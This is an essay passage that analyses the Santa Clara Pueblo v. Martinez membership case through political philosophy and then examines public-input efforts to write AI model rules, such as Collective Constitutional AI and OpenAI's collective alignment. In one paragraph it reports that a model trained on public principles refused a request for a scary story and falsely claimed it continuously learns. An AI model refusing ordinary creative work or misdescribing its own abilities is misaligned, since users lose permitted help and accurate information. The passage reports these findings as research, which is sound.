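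According to Berger (2004), in *Indian Policy and the Imagined Indian Woman*, the federal Indian Health Service also refused for years to treat the children because, under the rule, the tribe had not enrolled them. The refusals ended in 1968, when the Bureau of Indian Affairs gave the children their own census numbers.

Martinez first asked the Pueblo to recognise her daughter Audrey in 1946, and from 1963 she campaigned constantly. Her representative refused to raise the matter in council, so she got the governor's permission to speak there herself. She and other women who had married outsiders formed a committee and brought the whole Pueblo together to discuss the rule. She did not go to a lawyer until 1971.

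### What the courts decided

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does not bind tribes, which governed themselves before the Constitution existed. But in 1968 Congress passed the Indian Civil Rights Act, which forbids tribes from denying anyone under their authority "the equal protection of its laws". Martinez and her daughter relied on that phrase.

The trial judge, Mechem, ruled for the Pueblo. He accepted that Audrey was culturally a Santa Claran, and that the rule admitted some men's children who had grown up far away and spoke no Tewa. But he thought the people of Santa Clara should decide which of their values to keep, since they had to live with the result. He wrote that a court that overruled them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it".

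Judge Doyle (1976) wrote the appeal court's decision in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo*, which reversed the lower court's ruling. He weighed the tribe's interest against the individual's and found that the Pueblo had not shown how the rule helped its culture survive. Before 1939 the council had admitted several children of women who had married outsiders, so he did not accept the rule as Santa Clara's tradition. He also thought the Pueblo could have dealt with the pressure on its land without discriminating by sex.

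In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to one without deciding whether the rule was fair or lawful. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion dealt only with whether a federal court could hear the case. A tribe is immune from lawsuits unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and Congress had not done so in the 1968 Act. The Pueblo's governor had no such immunity, but the Act let people into federal court only through a petition for habeas corpus, which prisoners use to challenge their detention. Congress had rejected proposals for wider federal review, and Marshall concluded that it had deliberately left other disputes to the tribes.

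The Act still required the Pueblo to treat people equally, but only the Pueblo's own institutions could enforce that duty. Marshall added that Congress could open the federal courts to such claims if tribes failed to respect people's rights.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress could not have meant to leave people's rights to "the very tribal authorities alleged to have violated them". At Santa Clara the council both made the laws and judged disputes about them, so Martinez would have had to ask the council to strike down its own rule. His objection applied beyond Santa Clara, because only 117 of the country's 287 tribal governments had courts in 1976.

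### A shared understanding of what?

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) contains the best-known philosophical argument for letting a community live by its own norms. Walzer held that no universal principle determines who should get goods such as medical care, public office or membership. The right distribution depends on what each good means to a society's members, so a society is just if it follows their shared understandings. On this view, a judge who measured the Pueblo's rule against American ideas of equality would be applying another society's standard.

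Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book that year, objected that people who disagree about justice have no shared understanding to be faithful to. Americans disagree about how far medical care should depend on ability to pay, and studying what medicine means to them will not settle that disagreement. Dworkin added that people appeal to justice to criticise their society's practices, which would make little sense if those practices defined justice.

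The history of Santa Clara supports Dworkin. In the late 1920s and early 1930s its members disagreed so sharply about traditional customs that they had two governors, neither of whom recognised the other. The constitution of 1935 was a compromise between the two sides. Four years later the council adopted the rule at issue in the case, and by the 1960s a committee of women was trying to change it.

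Walzer's answer was that where members disagree, a just society provides ways for them to express and settle the disagreement. Martinez got a hearing from the council and a meeting of the whole Pueblo. But she was challenging a rule of the same body that kept turning her down, which was also White's complaint.

The two sides also agreed on more than Dworkin's objection suggests. Martinez accepted that the council had the power to set membership rules and that the Pueblo's culture deserved protection. She challenged only the use of sex as a criterion. Any understanding the members shared covered who should set the rules but not what the rules should be.

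Another part of Walzer's book supports Martinez more. He argued that a democratic state may choose whom to admit but must offer citizenship to people who live and work under its laws, because otherwise its citizens rule them as tyrants. Audrey Martinez had lived under the Pueblo's laws since birth, and the constitution let the council expel non-members, but not members, for breaking them. A small tribe has more reason than a state to fear that newcomers will outvote its existing members. At Santa Clara, though, the 150 to 200 non-members made up only 11 to 14 per cent of residents, and some had grown up there.

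### Who says what the tradition is?

At the trial, the Pueblo argued that the 1939 rule had merely put an ancient custom in writing. Mechem was not fully persuaded, since any fixed rule broke with the older practice of deciding each case individually. He did find that Santa Clara had traditionally expected family name and residence to follow the man, and that this expectation still had some force. He cited the Pueblo's 1971 list of absent voters, on which 89 of the 148 members were women. But the rule could have produced that imbalance. After 1939, a woman who had married an outsider could not pass on her land to her children, which gave her a reason to leave that a man in her position did not have.

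Uma Narayan, a philosopher who grew up in India, examines arguments of this kind in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). She points out that every culture changes, and that powerful people accept some changes as harmless while treating others as a betrayal, which she calls selective labelling. Santa Clara adopted a written constitution, secret ballots and a sheriff in 1935, yet its governor told the trial court that a rule adopted in 1939 was "the only way we can protect and preserve our culture". Narayan's argument means that he had to give a reason beyond the rule's age, though it does not show that he was wrong about what the Pueblo needed.

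Seyla Benhabib argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look like unified wholes mainly from outside, while their members tell competing stories about what they are. She would let groups govern some of their own affairs on three conditions: members have equal rights whatever their sex, nobody is assigned to a group merely by birth, and people are free to leave. The 1939 rule plainly fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because Audrey Martinez considered herself a Santa Claran but the council classified her by her parents' marriage.

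Benhabib's second condition is harder for a tribe to accept than for a church. Members of Santa Clara share a fixed amount of land, and many Americans with no tie to any tribe say they have Native ancestry. A tribe that had to admit everyone who identified with it could soon lose control of its land. The condition is more plausible if it only requires a tribe to consider how a person has lived. Audrey Martinez still had a strong claim under that reading.

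Amartya Sen cited disagreement within cultures to challenge governments rather than councils. In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and other Asian leaders argued that Asians valued order, family and community above individual rights, so Western critics should not expect them to adopt Western freedoms. Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, with about 60 per cent of the world's people, had no single set of values, and that its old traditions included tolerance and dissent as well as obedience. Confucius, for example, advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. The leaders who spoke for Asian values had chosen the parts of the tradition that suited them, and Asian dissidents often criticised these same leaders.

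Sen's argument works best against a claim about what everybody in a region believes. It has less force against Santa Clara, a community of fewer than 1,400 members who shared a language, land and constitution. The Pueblo could admit that its members disagreed and still claim the right to decide. That right depended on authorised representation, to which the Pueblo had a fairly good claim because every member over 18 could vote. The weakness was the boundary problem, since the council's membership rule also determined who could vote on it in future.

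### Protection from outsiders and power over members

Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) separates two things a group may want when it asks for special rights. External protections shield the group from the decisions of the larger society, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit what its members may do, often in the name of tradition. Kymlicka thinks liberals should generally support external protections, which can make groups more equal, and reject internal restrictions, which limit members' freedom to question and revise their way of life.

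The 1939 rule protected scarce land from the claims of new families, but it put the whole burden on women who married outsiders and on their children. A rule that treated men and women alike might have protected the land as well. Suppose 20 men and 20 women marry outsiders and each couple has four children. The 1939 rule admits the men's 80 children and excludes the women's 80. If half of all 160 children grow up in the Pueblo, a rule that admits only those children also adds 80 members. It protects the land equally well and selects people who know the culture. These invented numbers illustrate why Doyle thought the Pueblo had other options.

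On Kymlicka's view, Martinez was right to object to the rule, but the Supreme Court was also right not to overturn it. He separates the question of whether a group's rule is unjust from the question of who may force the group to change it. Because national minorities such as Indian tribes governed themselves before the larger state absorbed them, often by force, he would treat them much like foreign countries and allow coercion only against gross abuses such as slavery or mass expulsion. Outsiders may still criticise the rule, negotiate with the group and support reformers inside it.

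Susan Moller Okin thought this approach overlooked who holds power inside groups. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she argued that one aim of most cultures has been men's control of women, and that group rights can strengthen the men who usually speak for the group. She wanted women, especially younger ones, to take part whenever a state negotiates such rights. She also warned that a state that looks only at official rules will miss much discrimination, because it happens at home.

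Santa Clara's official rule was itself discriminatory, and it closely fits Okin's account of who is harmed by group autonomy. But other tribes have the opposite rule. The law professor Gloria Valencia-Weber describes the Onondaga Nation in New York, where clans follow the mother's line (Valencia-Weber, Swentzell and Petoskey 2015, in *40 Years of the Indian Civil Rights Act*). There the children of men who marry outsiders lose some of the benefits of membership, and an all-male council voted to keep that rule. Berger finds that among tribes that organised under the same federal law as Santa Clara, rules that exclude men's children appear to be more common than rules that exclude women's. Group rights can therefore entrench discrimination against either sex, and finding out which requires examining each group, because a general theory of male power does not predict it.

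### The freedom to leave

Chandran Kukathas asks much less of groups. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a cultural community is an association like any other and that its authority rests on its members' willingness to stay. He thinks outsiders should leave even an illiberal community alone, as long as its members are free to go and a wider society will take them. He accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but denies that the prospect of such a loss makes them unfree.

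Critics reply that a right to leave means little if a person who uses it loses everything. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony for changing their religion could take no share of the property they had spent their lives building up. Under a 2015 provision in Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), members who give up their membership have 30 days to move out of their homes on Pueblo land. They lose the right to vote, farm and hunt there, and they can never rejoin or apply to live there as non-members. Anyone in the Pueblo who helps them use a member's rights can be fined up to $1,000.

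Even if leaving the Pueblo had been easy, it would not have helped Julia Martinez, because she wanted her children to belong to it. Threatening to leave would not have given her any power over the council either, since the council was trying to reduce the number of claims on its land. Kukathas could answer that an association may refuse new members as well as lose old ones. That is reasonable for strangers who apply to join, but these children were born into a member's family and had never lived anywhere else.

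### Dividing the decision

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Ayelet Shachar proposes that the group and the state share authority over the same people, with each controlling only part of a dispute. In family law, for example, a religious community might decide who is married under its own rules, while the state decides how a couple divides its property. Members could turn to one authority if the other failed to protect them. Shachar hopes this would give groups a reason to treat vulnerable members better, since they could otherwise lose influence over them.

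Some of this had already happened to the Martinez family. Religious leaders let the children take part in ceremonies, the federal government gave them medical care, and the council refused them membership. Shachar's approach would go further by separating the symbolic question of who is a Santa Claran from practical ones such as who may stay in a dead parent's house. If the council kept control of enrolment but another body guaranteed the children their home, the rule would do them much less harm.

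The home stands on the tribe's land, so a federal guarantee would take a decision about that land away from the Pueblo, and land was a large part of the dispute. But the 1935 constitution let the council define "member" separately for land, and Mechem noted that it could apparently have used different criteria there. The council could have let women's children inherit their mothers' homes without giving them a vote, and no outside court would have had to intervene.

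### The case for leaving it to the Pueblo

Skenandore (2002), a lawyer of Oneida and Potawatomi descent, agrees that the rule discriminated against women but still thinks the Supreme Court was right. She argues that tribes are governments and that deciding who belongs is a basic power of government. In her view, non-Native feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon ask Julia Martinez to choose between being a woman and being a Santa Claran, when she was always both. Skenandore argues that federal review, which she calls "judicial imperialism", would imply that tribal institutions are incompetent until they reach the answers Americans prefer.

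History makes that charge more credible. Berger recounts that American officials repeatedly justified their control of tribes as a way of rescuing Indian women. In many tribes women did the farming and had rights over the land. Officials mistook their work for slavery and tried to replace them in the fields with men. When the government divided tribal land among "heads of households", it assumed or even insisted that these were men. A policy that was supposed to free women could therefore take away their property. People who know this history have good reason to be suspicious when another federal institution offers to help.

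Judith Resnik, a legal scholar, suggested that the 1939 rule itself reflected federal influence, since the Pueblo had set up its council under a federal law at a time when American law also subordinated women. Skenandore replies that this argument would deny tribes the right to change, because any custom they revised would stop counting as theirs. Her reply is convincing about who should decide on the rule, but it doesn't settle whether the rule was a good one. Tribal judges could also deal with federal influence themselves, using the Indigenous method that Fletcher (2025) proposes for interpreting tribal laws, including those that colonizers imposed or influenced.

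Rina Swentzell, a scholar from Santa Clara, had married a non-Indian, so her children were not members, though her brother's were. Speaking alongside Valencia-Weber and colleagues, she said the community had been overjoyed by the 1978 judgment. She said the Pueblo's men dealt with outsiders but came every morning to ask her great-grandmother, one of five leading women, what they should do. Two of her children lived in the Pueblo in houses that everyone recognised as theirs, and she was sure nobody would throw them out. She expected the Pueblo to resolve the problem in its own way.

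Her account corrects the impression that the rule drove families away, and the Martinez family also stayed. But the children stayed because others allowed it, which is less secure than having a right to stay. Her memory of universal joy also calls for some caution, because Valencia-Weber, on the same panel, said that Santa Clara had always had a core of people who favoured equal treatment for women. They may have welcomed the Pueblo's victory over federal control while disliking the rule.

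### How the rule changed

The Pueblo eventually changed the rule. Its members voted overwhelmingly for a change in the spring of 2012, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). The vote left the details to the council, which repealed the 1939 rule by resolution on 18 December 2014. The US Secretary of the Interior approved the repeal two months later, so even this internal reform went through federal review.

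This supports the claim that members can correct their own rules, but the correction came 36 years after the judgment, and Julia Martinez had died in 2000. Anyone who defends the Supreme Court's decision has to accept that delay, because a ruling in her favour could have given her children a place in the Pueblo while she was alive.

Berger argues that outside pressure may have caused some of the delay, because it made defending the rule seem like defending the Pueblo. Paul Tafoya, the governor who had told the court that the rule was essential, later led efforts to change it and said in 1997 that it had "caused suffering everywhere". The Hopi in neighbouring Arizona, whose rule favoured mothers, changed theirs in 1993 without comparable attention from outsiders. However, two tribes are too few to prove that outside pressure prolonged the rule after 1978, and such pressure can't explain why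 the council kept refusing Martinez for 25 years before she hired a lawyer.

Other tribes have changed their rules after asking their people. Members of Isleta Pueblo, also in New Mexico, voted 775 to 554 to halve the share of Isleta ancestry required for membership, according to the unofficial count in *Isleta Pueblo set to change blood quantum standard after vote* (2016). Ysleta del Sur Pueblo in Texas surveyed its people first, and more than 70 per cent of those it approached responded, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Project Tiwahu*. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to drop the ancestry requirement. The council did so in 2015, and enrolment rose from 1,718 to 3,462. A similar survey in Santa Clara in the 1970s would have shown the courts whether members supported the council's rule.

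Some tribes have also used self-government to expel existing members. *In Search of a Remedy* (2015) attributes these expulsions chiefly to the casino income that tribes share among their members. People who lose their membership have few places to appeal outside the tribe, but the tribe itself may again provide a remedy. At Grand Ronde in Oregon, voters restricted disenrollment after a mass expulsion, according to OPB's *Grand Ronde members vote to limit disenrollment* (2022).

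Santa Clara's new rules treat mothers and fathers alike, but people whom the old rule excluded must still apply for membership. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026), applicants born to one member and one outsider before the old rule was repealed must say how well they speak Tewa, whether they have taken part in community life and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. The council generally favours people who live in the Pueblo and have become part of its culture, which is close to the test that Martinez's lawyers preferred to one based on sex. But it need not give reasons for refusing someone, and no court may review its decision. Applicants whose families lost membership generations ago must first get each excluded ancestor admitted in turn, including any who have died.

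Successful applicants begin as conditional members, who cannot vote and generally cannot hold land. A boy born in 2013 to a Santa Clara mother and an outside father would keep that status until he was at least 18. His sister, born in 2015, could become a full member as a baby if a majority of the council agreed.

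## Collective Constitutional AI: writing a model's rules from a sample of the public

Unlike members of Santa Clara Pueblo, who could vote for the council that made their rules, chatbot users don't elect the developer's staff who usually write the chatbot's rules. In 2023 Anthropic sought the public's help in writing them. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that had already gathered public views on AI through what it calls Alignment Assemblies. They asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that people agreed about. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first of its kind.

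### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model does much of the judging that human raters do in ordinary preference training. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices become training data. Because the principles are in plain English, a developer can replace its own list with somebody else's without changing the rest of the method.

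A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. To take part, people had to say that they had recently read news about generative AI or ChatGPT and had discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without this filter, the team had received many spam submissions, even after trying to explain the topic to participants.

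Participants then used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote on each other's short statements. They could choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and could add a statement of their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. They deliberately included some that contradicted each other, such as a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences and another that it should do the reverse.

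The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too unclear to understand, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

### Finding rules that both groups accept

Huang and colleagues selected statements with a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. They worried that under the simplest rule, keeping the statements with the most support, a large group could outvote a small one every time.

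Polis first finds groups of people who vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, then uses principal components analysis to reduce that space to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. People who vote alike are close together on the map. Polis then divides the map into groups using k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Polis forms the groups from people's votes, not from their age, party or religion.

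The experiment produced two groups, of 708 and 386 people. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the groups add up to 1,094 when they report 1,002 participants.

For each group, Polis then estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

group agreement = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 work like two additional voters, one who agrees and one who doesn't. They stop a statement from getting a perfect score because a single person voted for it. The measure then multiplies the results for all the groups. In this example, there are 100 voters in one group and 20 in the other:

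| | Larger group | Smaller group | Pooled support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 90 of 100 agree | 8 of 20 agree | 82% | 0.36 |
| Statement two | 70 of 100 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement one scores 91/102 × 9/22, or 0.36, and statement two scores 71/102 × 15/22, or 0.47. More people agree with statement one, but statement two scores higher because most of the smaller group rejects statement one.

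The 275 real statements had scores that ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The company's earlier document therefore determined how many of the public's rules were kept. The lowest score among them was about 0.72, which two equally supportive groups would reach only if about 85 per cent of each agreed.

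Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to produce a "Public" constitution of 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This format can weaken a rule. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", but under the finished principle the model only has to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment", so it must still pick one even if both responses are harassing.

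### How the trained model differed

Anthropic trained one model on the Public constitution and another on its own, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution. The data and settings were otherwise the same, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the rules. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

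The two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them equally helpful. On harm, they differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A gap of that size means raters would prefer one model in about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

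The clearest benefit was on a test of social bias. The test uses questions about people that don't include enough information to answer them, to see whether a model relies on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

On a test of political opinions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, as its principles on impartiality encourage. People may not want a chatbot to repeat their own opinions, so a model can follow the public's rules and still sound less like the public. This is another reason not to treat a low alignment score as a fault.

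Some of the public's rules also had effects that participants may not have expected. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the Public model refused a request for a scary story about death. Another favours answers that show learning and improvement. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving, while the Standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from conversations. These are single answers to prompts the researchers designed to bring out differences between the models, so they don't show how often the models respond this way.

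Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the rules changes the model, but weaker evidence that the model follows the rules the public asked for.

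### Which public?

The participants offer descriptive representation at best, so their value as representatives depends on how well they resembled the population. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) called the sample "roughly representative", and the later paper called it representative without the "roughly".

The filter is the main reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone who had read about ChatGPT and never brought it up with friends would fail the filter. People who ignored AI in 2023 may also have been more wary of it, and matching the sample by age and income does not correct for that. A chatbot's rules can matter a good deal to people who don't follow AI news, particularly if employers or schools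 later give them little choice about using it.

Huang and colleagues sampled Americans partly because several members of the team lived in the United States and knew it well. They say that the results cannot represent people elsewhere, but the choice of country affected the rules. The Standard constitution has four principles against harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The Public constitution has none, even though the researchers' starting statements included one that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. If Anthropic had used the Public constitution in a worldwide product, Americans would have removed a protection that mostly benefits other people.

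Huang and colleagues reply to some of these doubts with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. Every participant had the same opportunity to vote and propose rules. This is a reasonable answer to participants who were outvoted, but not to people who had no vote. The researchers also do not claim that the result is the will of the American public. They published their data, and did not analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to avoid claiming to speak for those groups.

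The best defense of the project is that the alternative was worse. Anthropic notes in its short summary of the project that a small number of AI developers otherwise set most of a model's values, with little chance for the public to contribute. The project consulted a thousand screened Americans, a broader group than the staff of one company.

The participants had no control over how Anthropic used their rules. The team told them in their instructions that it would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly, but Anthropic kept control of Claude's own constitution. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that the experiment had led it to add a principle on disability rights. Members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly could also only make recommendations, but the whole electorate then voted on the main question.

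### How the grouping affects the rules

Group-aware consensus depends on how the clustering divides people into groups. Suppose a different method had divided the 120 people in the example above into two groups of 60, with each statement's supporters split evenly between the groups. Statement one would then have 49 supporters in each group and score 0.65, and statement two would have 42 in each and score 0.48. This would reverse the ranking of the two statements, even though the votes are the same.

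Analysts therefore need to check whether the groups are real. K-means will divide people into two groups even if their opinions vary smoothly. The participants also voted on fewer than one in seven of the 275 statements on average, so the method had to place them on the map with most of their opinions missing. Huang and colleagues used the standard Polis method, which at least kept them from choosing a grouping to suit a preferred result. They did not report how the constitution would change with a different grouping.

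*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern. This objection is only partly fair, because the measure gives the smaller group a near-veto. If all 708 people in the larger group supported a statement and the other 386 split evenly, 82 per cent of participants would support it, but the score would be about 0.5 and the statement would fail.

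The objection is stronger for a minority too small to form a group of its own. Suppose that 33 people, 3 per cent of the participants, belong to a faith that finds a rule offensive. All of them are in the smaller group and vote against the rule, while 95 per cent of everybody else votes for it. The rule scores about 0.82, which is easily enough for inclusion. The measure protects a minority only if its members differ from other people on enough statements to show up as a cluster, so it does not protect an internal minority with one serious complaint.

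### What disappears with the divisive statements

The researchers had marked eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial. Seven of those have no close counterpart in the Public constitution. Five concerned free speech, democracy, marginalised communities, historical injustice and non-Western perspectives. The other two were rival statements about individual liberty and the common good, which Huang and colleagues give as examples of statements that failed because the groups did not agree on them.

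Some of the remaining statements are hard to disagree with, such as that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes. On a typical statement with no "Pass" votes, about 87 per cent of voters would have been on one side. They suggest that public participation could help people get past partisan divides, but acknowledge that people often agree about general rules and disagree about how to apply them. The low polarization may partly reflect how general the statements were.

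The public principles don't settle the case of the 24-year-old who wants to rent a flat. Under one, the model should respect human autonomy, which favours helping her move. Under another, it should encourage the common good and help communities flourish together, which her parents could cite for their side. Either of the two rival statements would have established which consideration to put first, but the groups disagreed about them. The researchers therefore dropped both, and say they left trade-offs between principles "up to the model".

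There is a good argument for dropping them anyway, because a rule in the constitution applies to every user and a company should be reluctant to impose one that a large group rejects. But the model still has to answer the daughter, and without a rule, its answer depends on its earlier training, which the participants did not discuss or vote on. The researchers could instead have written the disagreement into a rule, for example by telling the model that people differ about liberty and the common good and that it should explain both views.

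Participants might also have settled some disagreements if they had talked to each other. They voted alone and gave no reasons, while members of the Irish Assembly spent five weekends hearing evidence on abortion. Huang and colleagues suggest that future processes add discussion and show participants examples of a model's behaviour, so they can see what an abstract rule would do.

### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

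For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of abstract rules. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

To compare these views with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a GPT-5 model rank the same answers by that document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training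 rather than from the rules.

Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided internally which to accept. One accepted change was a small clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the topic, politician or party, according to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consulting firm's summary. OpenAI included that wording in the October 2025 Model Spec.

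OpenAI declined two larger changes. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. The October 2025 rules still prohibit, for example, a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also bars campaigns from using its products for individualised messages, even if a person reviews each one. The other proposal was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI accepted this in principle but said it needed more work on safeguards. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date a year later, after several delays.

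OpenAI had some good reasons to refuse. Participants judged one answer at a time, and OpenAI notes that they did not have to weigh erotica against children's safety or consider what happens when millions of people can order tailored propaganda. Someone has to consider these effects on people outside the conversation. But the public was advising OpenAI, which still decided which norms to adopt. OpenAI says that it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the change comes in the chain of command, and it did not go back to participants to check that it had understood them.

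The company also focused on preferences shared across the whole sample, which treats Kenyan and Japanese participants as one group. It left disagreement for later work and suggested that it might eventually offer several defaults based on different values.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of that disagreement in *CoVal*. The same participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each request and could add their own. After cleaning, the full dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include Islamic context.

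A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and is supposed to leave out any that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The answer about Senegal, for example, lost its Islamic context. In another request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short version's criteria require the model to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A religious parent would hardly call that neutral, so the step meant to remove conflicting criteria left this conflict in place.

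In a later test with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Like national averages, the criteria predict a group's combined view better than they predict what one person wants.

### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Polis can only accept or reject statements that people have already written. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in *Science* meant to write statements that everyone in a small group can support. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion between equals makes political decisions legitimate.

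People in Britain wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote new versions based on their criticisms.

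More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. The researchers had picked the human mediators at random from the participants, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Groups were also less divided after the process. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. They got similar results from an online citizens' assembly that resembled the British population.

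This might have produced acceptable versions of some statements that the American participants rejected. A group split over liberty and the common good could have looked for wording that said when each should come first. But a skilful writer can also win agreement by being vague, so higher approval could reflect either a real compromise or vague wording. In later work, Tessler and colleagues argued that such systems could help large numbers of people deliberate on equal terms, which is hard to arrange in person, but that many practical and theoretical problems remain.

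Another approach is to represent a population with several statements instead of one. Sara Fish and colleagues, in work they call generative social choice, used a language model to produce five statements that together represented the opinions of 100 Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The method chooses statements so that any large enough group with a common view gets one, and 93 of the 100 people felt mostly or perfectly represented. This works for describing a divided public, but a developer who needs one rule for a model would still have to choose among the five or find a way to use them all.

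### Claude's constitution of 2026

Public consultation has not replaced rules written by staff. OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment, which it has called a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher there, wrote significant parts, and other colleagues contributed. They took comments from outside experts and Claude models but did not put the document to a public vote like the one in 2023.

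Under the new constitution, Claude should give people of many traditions, religions and worldviews reason to welcome it and, where it can, act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. It should help people on their own terms, respect existing ways of life and be wary of making the world more uniform. It does not have to be bland or please everyone. On questions that divide informed people because their values differ, such as abortion, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should speak plainly.

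Unlike counting votes, asking what people could reasonably accept includes people no survey reached, such as users outside the United States. Its weakness is that the reasonable person is hypothetical, as in American obscenity law, and can't be consulted, so Anthropic, and then Claude, must decide which objections are reasonable.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would move more of that decision to users and communities. In *Positive Alignment*, they want communities to be able to customise AI systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. That would reduce the power of any single company's staff, but it would also raise the problem of Santa Clara again, because each community would need a way to decide who belongs to it and what to do about members who disagree.

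The constitution does not settle the daughter's request either. Claude is meant to help her on her own terms and also to respect her parents' way of life, and it has to judge how much weight each deserves.

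## The Community Alignment dataset: what a model should do when a country is divided

Written rules leave many cases open, and in those cases a model's answers depend largely on its training. If all the answers that raters compare in preference training express the same values, the raters' choices can't reveal their disagreements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers often express such a narrow range of values. To widen that range, the researchers, most of them at Meta, released Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices.

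One example in the Community Alignment paper is a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others don't. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the developer records a preference for secular comfort.

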